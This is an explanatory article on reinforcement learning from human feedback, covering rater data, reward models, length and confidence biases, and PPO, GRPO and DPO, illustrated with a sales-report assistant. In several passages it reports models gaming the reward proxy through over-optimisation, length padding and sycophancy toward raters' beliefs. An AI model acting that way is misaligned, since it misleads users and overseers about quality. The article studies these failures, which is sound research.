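# Training language models with human feedback to communicate and complete tasks

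## What the training is for and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People judge a model's responses, usually by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. Together with several related methods, RLHF turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks.

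Many of those tasks take more than one exchange. Suppose a manager types "a short report on last quarter's sales" into an assistant with access to her company's sales database. The request leaves open who will read the report and how short it should be, so the assistant asks. She answers that it is for the regional heads and should fit on one page. The assistant queries the database, writes the page, and adds a note that the northern region has entered nothing for the final month, so its total covers only two months. The manager replies that she wanted the figures net of returned goods. The assistant queries the database again and sends a new page.

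The manager uses natural language to instruct and correct the assistant, and the assistant uses it to clarify and report. She can ask for a good one-page sales report even though nobody could write down a formula for one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that people will probably need words to specify complex goals, and gave this as a reason to apply human feedback to language models. They thought language was particularly important when an agent has to communicate back so that a person can supervise it accurately. The note about the missing month is an example. The manager never sees the database query, so without the note she would take a page with an incomplete regional total for a good one, and a developer who trained on her approval would be rewarding the omission. Her correction about returned goods repairs this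 page and is also evidence of what a better first attempt would have contained.

### Why predicting text does not make an assistant

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage $s_1, \dots, s_k$:

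$$p(s_1,\dots,s_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a very large collection of text so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. To produce text, the program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text so far, and repeats.

A model can learn a great deal this way and still be nearly useless to talk to. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has had only pretraining, might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is a likely piece of text. He also shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant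 breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at the second. The intentions they want a model to follow include unstated ones, such as a manager's expectation that the figures will be true.

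An obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample requests and developers continue the next-token training on those responses. This teaches the question-and-answer format well enough, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. If a demonstration says that sales "fell" to 4.2 million, the training treats both "declined" and "4.8" as departures from the text, although "declined" is a synonym and "4.8" is a false figure. The training also pushes the model to imitate weak demonstrations along with good ones.

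Demonstrations are also laborious to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. Most people could say which of two sales reports they would rather receive, for example. This is the practical reason for using preference comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two responses or two conversations, as the basic unit of data.

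### Policy, reward and a goal the model cannot see

Reinforcement learning provides the terms for describing how training uses such choices. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. In Liu and colleagues' account of language models, the prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, and the model is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reward $r(x, y)$ measures how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. Training makes responses with higher reward more probable.

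A turn is one message from the user or one response from the model, and a conversation is a sequence of turns. By the time the assistant writes its sales report, $x$ contains everything so far: the request, the assistant's question, the manager's answer and whatever the database returned. The standard RLHF set-up that Lambert describes is much simpler. Each episode is one prompt and one response, the prompt comes from a dataset, and the response has no influence on the next prompt. In the sales example, the response does affect what comes next, because the manager mentions the regional heads in answer to the assistant's question. If a rater scores that question on its own, the reward doesn't reflect the better report it made possible, unless the rater happened to imagine that report.

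The question was worth asking because the manager knew something the assistant did not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive reward according to the human's reward function, but the robot does not know that function at first. The best joint strategies include active teaching by the human, active learning by the robot, and actions meant to communicate. These behaviors follow from shared reward and unequal information, so no one has to add them as extra rules. The paper also proves that a human who does what would be optimal in isolation is not playing the game optimally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game. In their solutions,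 the human acted to teach the robot, and the robot attained higher value for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

The human in these games knows her own reward function completely. A real manager may not realize she wanted net figures until she sees the gross ones, so the theory probably understates how much has to happen in conversation.

RLHF also involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The first is about what people in general value in a response, which developers estimate during training from raters' comparisons. The second is about what a particular user wants, which the model has to infer from the messages in the conversation, since its parameters ordinarily no longer change. Ratings from other people cannot reveal whether a particular manager wants one page or five, but they can make the model more likely to find out, provided that the reward gives credit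 for doing so.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Training agents on human approval is older than chat assistants. In an early method, TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first to resemble modern RLHF, people scored an agent's actions as it went along. Current practice derives directly from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used human comparisons to train game-playing agents and simulated robots. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward for it. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. While the agent acted in its environment and trained on the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its behaviour and a neural network refitted the estimate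 to their choices.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to agents that had trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved substantially on most of the seven games, but the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method also worked for a behaviour with no ready-made reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the cooperative game above in which the human may interact only by stating preferences, so raters could not explain anything to the robot or answer questions from it.

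In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. It needed very little data to change the model's style. After people had chosen the best of four continuations 5,000 times, the tuned model's text was preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarising articles. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. One suspected reason for the copying was that some raters had treated it as a quick sign of accuracy.

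A year later, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. Some of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rate by about five points, but the larger feedback-trained model still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time.

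Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to written instructions of all kinds in a model called InstructGPT, and OpenAI (2022) then adapted it to dialogue for ChatGPT. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. To collect comparisons, the developers took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them, so each judgment was about one message rather than the whole conversation. OpenAI listed among the model's limitations that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, when ideally it would have asked. Judging single messages may have contributed to this, although OpenAI does not make that connection in its announcement.

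### Who supplies the judgment in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Lambert divides post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches format and the basics of following a request. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, deals with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest method uses verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check such as a unit test or comparison with a known answer to a mathematics problem. The proportions vary widely between models. Tülu 3 used roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a model built for reasoning, went through a large stage of training on reasoning problems with automatic checks, after which its developers returned to preference reward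 models to refine it for general use.

Language models now also do much of the judging. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two responses follows them better. More recently, developers have used rubrics, which are checklists that a language model writes for a particular prompt. A language-model judge, which scores responses in place of a person, then applies the checklist. Cost is a major reason for this shift. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a model's costs less than a cent.

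For the sales report, a program could check that the regional totals match the database, and a judge with a rubric could check that every region appears and that the page mentions the missing month. Somebody would have to ask people whether regional heads would find the page useful and whether the assistant's opening question was welcome, at least until a judge has a record of agreeing with people's answers.

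Research on long reports shows how these sources of reward can be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write scoring rubrics, using pairs of reports in which people preferred one. A rubric earns reward if it scores the preferred report higher, loses a point if it fails a format check, and receives a further score for quality from a language-model judge. Scores from the finished rubrics then serve as the reward for training the agent that writes the reports. Only the reward for scoring the preferred report higher is based directly on people's comparisons, which influence the report-writing agent only through the rubrics.

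According to Lambert, the work left to people is mostly judging what is hard to check: tone, style, and which of two acceptable answers is better. Some developers also send difficult comparisons to human raters and leave the rest to models. People still write many of the requests that models practise on in training, and they work on tasks at the limit of what current models can do. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies weigh human against model judgments in their latest systems. Lambert expects human data to remain in use, but he notes that nobody has studied whether it gives finer control over a finished product.

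His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy with little bias, while model judgments are consistent but more biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias the labels share. For example, language models tend to favour their own style of writing, and collecting more of their judgments won't correct this. Human judgments still have some bias. Raters often prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them, and the second preference can teach a model sycophancy, which means affirming a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy.

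## How people's judgments become a reward model

Before developers can fit a reward model to people's judgments, they have to decide which raters to hire, what to tell them and how much of a conversation to show them. They also have to decide whether raters should grade each response, rank several, or pick the better of two. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of their choices in 2022, and most of those choices were nearly opposite.

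### Ranking answers to other people's requests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured how well they spotted harmful responses and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. Those who passed got training, written instructions for each task, and a chat room where they could ask the researchers about difficult cases.

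Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page for an earlier version of the model. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and about 8% were chat. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. The rankings used to fit the reward model covered 33,000 requests.

The contractors hadn't written these requests, so OpenAI asked them to infer what the customer wanted as well as they could, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Skipping them keeps noise out of the data, but presumably also removes many requests where the best response is a clarifying question.

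Instructions to raters can also affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this partly explains such hedging.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Some of the gain over GPT-3 came from demonstrations, but raters also preferred InstructGPT to a model trained on demonstrations alone in 73% of comparisons. In tasks such as summarising, where a response should add nothing to its source, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who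 had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

### Choosing between two replies in a live conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's raters judged replies to their own messages. A crowd worker chatted with the assistant and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each of the assistant's turns, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

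Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these raters knew what they wanted, but they still had to judge a clarifying question before seeing what it led to.

Anthropic gave its workers few instructions. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise let them decide what counted as helpful. The researchers looked at the roughly twenty most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write interesting messages also judge responses well. Anthropic didn't select workers for agreement with the researchers. The researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

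The helpfulness data came in three batches. The first had 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model that had not yet learned from feedback. For the next 52,000, workers compared responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several candidates (usually 16). The last 22,000 involved models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for five weeks. Fresh data matters because the reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, and an assistant produces more of these pairs as it improves.

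In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, which gave another 44,000 comparisons. A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of the two largely solved this for large models. Crowd workers eventually preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against treating this as a measure of performance on real tasks.

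### From choices to a score

The usual way to connect choices with scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x,a)$ be the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the assistant has written two versions of a manager's sales report, and the reward model scores version $a$ at 2.5 and version $b$ at 1.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose $a$. A gap of 0 would mean an even split, a gap of 2 88%, and a gap of 3 95%.

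Nobody observes the scores, so developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. With the gap at 1, a rater who chooses $a$ adds a loss of 0.31, and a rater who chooses $b$ adds 1.31. Each choice also pushes on the gap in proportion to how unexpected it was. A vote for $a$ widens it with force 0.27, and a vote for $b$ narrows it with force 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose $a$, the pushes cancel ($73 \times 0.27 = 27 \times 0.73$) and the gap stays at 1. With 90 votes for $a$ it would settle at about 2.2.

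The scoring function is usually a language model whose final layer, which gives next-token probabilities, has been replaced by a layer that outputs one number. Since the same parameters score every prompt, people's judgments of old responses affect the scores of new ones.

Rankings can use the same loss once they are split into pairs. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses.

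Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can only reveal differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and for InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing how well the model fits the comparisons. A sales report that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

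A reward model's scores can be quite accurate for comparing responses to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices and found that a reward model fitted only to helpfulness data was very well calibrated: responses given a 73% chance of being preferred were chosen about 73% of the time. This held for responses like those in the training data, but it may not hold after the policy has learned to produce responses with much higher scores.

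### What a single number leaves out

A calibrated score can still be a poor summary of what people think, partly because it omits how strongly they prefer one response to another. Anthropic's workers could indicate this strength, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

The Bradley-Terry gap does not recover this information, because it depends on how many people agree and not on how much they care. Suppose two reports differ only by an ugly typo in one. If every rater picks the clean version, nothing in the data limits how large the gap can grow. Now suppose the only difference is a false regional total. If 54 raters in 100 miss the error and choose at random, about 27 will pick the false report, and the gap will be about 1. The false total matters far more to the manager, but the policy loses less reward for it.

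The score also leaves out the person's reasons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which the question was who is president of South Africa. One response was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. Any of these qualities could have decided the choice, and the training data would be the same. A reward model can separate them only if other comparisons include responses that differ in some of these qualities but not others.

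Finally, a single score merges raters who want different things. Suppose 73% of managers always want a one-page report and 27% always want five pages. Or suppose every manager is undecided and picks one page 73% of the time. The fitted scores for the two reports differ by 1 in both cases, so the scores can't be used to tell the cases apart. But in the first case, the assistant could do much better by asking which kind of manager it is talking to.

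Raters often disagree, even when they are carefully hired. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, screened 50 people with university degrees on ten easy comparisons, required nine correct answers, and kept 16 people. The figures below show the usual range, but they come from different tasks and can't be ranked against each other.

| Work | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
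|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | researchers with hired raters, best of four | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters with each other, better of two | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | raters with each other | 73% (training group), 77% (second group) |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with raters, better of two | about 63% |
| *HREF* | raters with each other | 60% to 74%, depending on the task |

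Random guessing would produce 25% agreement in the first row and 50% where there are two options. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or from the difficulty of the comparisons. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% when the least proficient raters made the hardest comparisons to about 85% when the most proficient raters made the easiest ones. Taking the majority view of three raters raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion.

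Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater because of cost, which makes it impossible to tell a mistake from a minority view. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that when raters disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group. They also say that their model reflects the preferences of their contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of customers from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

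### Length, confidence and other shortcuts

Raters are often short of time, and some qualities of a response are quicker to judge than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower a response's overall rating. One group of crowd workers graded 900 responses from 1 to 5 for quality, and another group marked each response for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered grades the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered them much less.

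Raters' judgments are also biased when they are asked specifically about accuracy. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then carefully checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all responses, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. This correlation alone can't show that assertive wording causes higher ratings, since better answers may simply sound more confident, but that explanation accounts less well for the missed errors. An assistant that notes missing sales data in a report could be rated lower for its caution, even though the note makes the report more trustworthy.

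The best-documented shortcut is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three sets of preferences and found that responses grew longer every time. In the question-answering set, which used human comparisons, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on that set, 27% on conversations with machine-made preferences, and 53% on technical questions with preferences taken from website upvotes.

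They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. In question answering, this policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, stopped the length-trained policy from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive ones.

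The raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores from the reward model fitted to their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to the fitting. The reward model learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length.

Correcting the data helped in some cases, but no correction worked on all three datasets. One correction removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On the technical questions, this made the policy's answers shorter than the starting model's, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On the human comparisons, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Another correction added artificial pairs in which a response written for the prompt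 beats a response written for a different prompt. This weakened the link between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but the resulting policy for conversations still did worse than ordinary RLHF.

To reduce the influence of confident wording on ratings, Hosking and colleagues suggest training raters properly, paying them to be careful, and combining several judgments of each response. They also found models with equally good ratings but quite different levels of assertiveness, so a model can be good without being overconfident. As of 2026, these problems are unsolved, and Liu and colleagues' survey still lists noisy and varying feedback among the main ones. They recommend better ways to choose which comparisons to collect, and estimates of how uncertain the fitted scores are.

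### Guidelines and language models in place of raters

A reward model is already a model that judges in a person's place, and it has one advantage over the people it imitates. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it had learned its task from crowd workers. Averaging out the workers' individual slips may explain this. (The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, so the result is only suggestive.)

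In another test, though, Bai and colleagues found three pairs on which the reward model was confidently wrong. In each, it scored a polished answer containing errors above an honest admission of ignorance. The worst of these answers, an explanation of American presidential elections, claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. People had written this answer for the test, but the reward model had been trained only on machine-written text, which may partly explain its failure.

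Developers can also use a general language model as the judge, as in constitutional AI. They put the guidelines they would have given to human raters in the judge's prompt, and its choices can be used in the same loss as human choices. If they revise the guidelines, they can have the judge relabel all the data.

Mistakes in the guidelines do more harm when the judge follows the text closely. Such a judge would apply a badly worded instruction, such as one that over-rewards hedging, to every comparison in the dataset. OpenAI's contractors could ask about an odd case in the chat room and use their own judgment when an instruction fitted badly.

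Machine-made preferences can contain the same shortcuts as human ones. In the conversation data that Singhal and colleagues used, a program prompted for one good answer and one bad answer, then labelled them accordingly, without anyone judging the pairs. The "good" response was longer in 63% of pairs, a stronger bias towards length than in the human comparisons. After the researchers balanced the data by length, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

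Errors of this kind are hard to notice if the same sort of judge also evaluates the result. Ziegler and colleagues had already pointed out that when the human raters who supplied the training data also test the policy, good ratings show that it has learned to satisfy them, not that their judgments capture what the developers care about. The same is true of language-model judges, so people who had no part in the training still need to make some of the comparisons.

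Some labels attributed to human raters may also come from chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters paid per item have a reason to cut corners, and that people in similar jobs increasingly use chatbots to do their work.

### Feedback, reward model and policy

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that arise in the human feedback, in the reward model, and in the policy. A fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. Within each group, they separate tractable problems, which better RLHF could solve, from fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They say the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft.

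The division is useful because the right remedy depends on the source of the problem. When raters overlook factual errors in confident prose, the feedback itself is wrong, and a reward model that predicts it perfectly will be wrong in the same way. Length bias is mostly a problem of the reward model, at least in the question-answering data, where raters' slight preference for longer answers became a dominant factor in the scores, so hiring better raters would do little to fix it. The policy then learns to write longer answers, and if training continues for too long, it over-optimises, meaning that the score keeps rising while quality falls.

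Casper and colleagues classify careless mistakes and unrepresentative hiring as tractable problems, and raters' susceptibility to confident but false answers as a fundamental one. They accept that better practice can reduce even a fundamental problem, so their view is compatible with the remedies that Hosking and colleagues propose. But it implies that no amount of training for raters should be expected to eliminate this susceptibility.

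Casper and colleagues also treat the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental. It affects assistants that work over many turns because long conversations take longer to read and are harder to judge well. With a fixed budget, developers can collect many careful judgments of short exchanges, or include more long conversations and accept fewer or poorer judgments. Either way, Casper and colleagues expect RLHF to be less effective in long conversations.

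## How the reward model changes what the language model says

If training did nothing except raise the reward model's score, the policy could drift a long way from sensible text towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for also keeping the policy close to the model it started from. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

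$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The expected reward is an average over prompts and over the responses the policy writes to them. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

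$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they come apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. One nat of divergence costs $\beta$ points of reward.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

For any prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

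$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is larger for responses with higher reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. At the best policy, moving a small amount of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula. The arbitrary zero point of the reward scores doesn't affect the policy, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies each exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

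Suppose a manager asks for last quarter's sales without saying whether she wants the figures gross or net of returns. The assistant can give gross figures as if there were no doubt, give them and mention the assumption, or ask which she wants. Suppose raters mildly prefer a finished answer over a clarifying question, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Probability after training |
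|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| Hedged answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Clarifying question | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The assistant now asks about one time in 24, down from one in five. Its average reward has risen from 0.65 to 0.87, with a penalty of 0.10 for its divergence of 0.19 nats. A policy that always guessed would earn a reward of 1.0, but a divergence penalty of 0.35 would reduce that to 0.65, about the same as the untrained model.

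Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 1 between these scores means that 73% of raters prefer the guess to the question, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Training multiplied the policy's own odds of guessing rather than asking by 7.4, which is 2.7 squared. In general, training multiplies the policy's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the power is ten, so even a 55–45 split among raters would shift the policy as much as the 73–27 split does here.

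In practice, $\beta$ can be much smaller still. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Their divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value of $\beta$, the ideal policy would give the top-scoring response almost every time, even if it led the next one by only 0.01. Actual training runs stop long before reaching this ideal, so the result depends a good deal on the training method and on when developers stop training.

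### Four ways to use the judgments

Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate the policy by training on samples, or use the scores in some other way.

OpenAI used **proximal policy optimization (PPO)** to train InstructGPT, and Anthropic used it to train its early assistant. PPO needs a set of prompts, the starting model and a reward model. The policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the score. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The advantage, $A$, is the actual score minus the expected score. At the start of the sales example, the average reward is 0.65, so the confident guess has an advantage of +0.35, the hedged answer −0.15 and the question −0.65. PPO makes responses with positive advantages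 more probable and the others less probable.

It also limits the size of each update. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the policy that produced the sample, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, and counting a whole response as one action, the policy gains nothing in this round by raising the guess from 0.5 to more than 0.6. (In practice the actions are tokens.) Clipping limits movement away from a recent policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty is what restrains the total distance from $\pi_0$.

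PPO needs a lot of computing resources because the policy has to generate new text throughout training, and because the standard version uses four large networks: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. It can also be unstable. Bai and colleagues had to stop some runs early, and had more trouble with smaller models. PPO reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

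**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A group of ten sales responses in the starting proportions would have advantages of +0.90 for each guess, −0.38 for each hedged answer and −1.66 for each question. The update then works much as in PPO. GRPO saves the memory and computation of one network, but needs several responses per prompt. If they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the rewards are. If the gaps between the three rewards were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, so a trivial preference can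 affect the policy as much as a serious one.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** needs only the starting model and a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023 with the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", which refers to a rearrangement of the ideal solution:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. This leaves a loss that a program can compute from the probabilities of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

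$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

In the sales example, the trained policy's value for this difference between guess and question is $0.225-(-0.775)=1$, the original gap in reward.

DPO takes little more compute than supervised fine-tuning because it doesn't generate or score text during training. But the policy learns only from the responses in the dataset, which may be very different from what it would now write. The loss depends on the difference between the two terms, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the freed probability may go to text that no rater has seen. If raters are unanimous about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever $\beta$ is. DPO can also over-optimise.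 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which direct methods of this kind first improved and then degraded as the policy moved away from its starting point.

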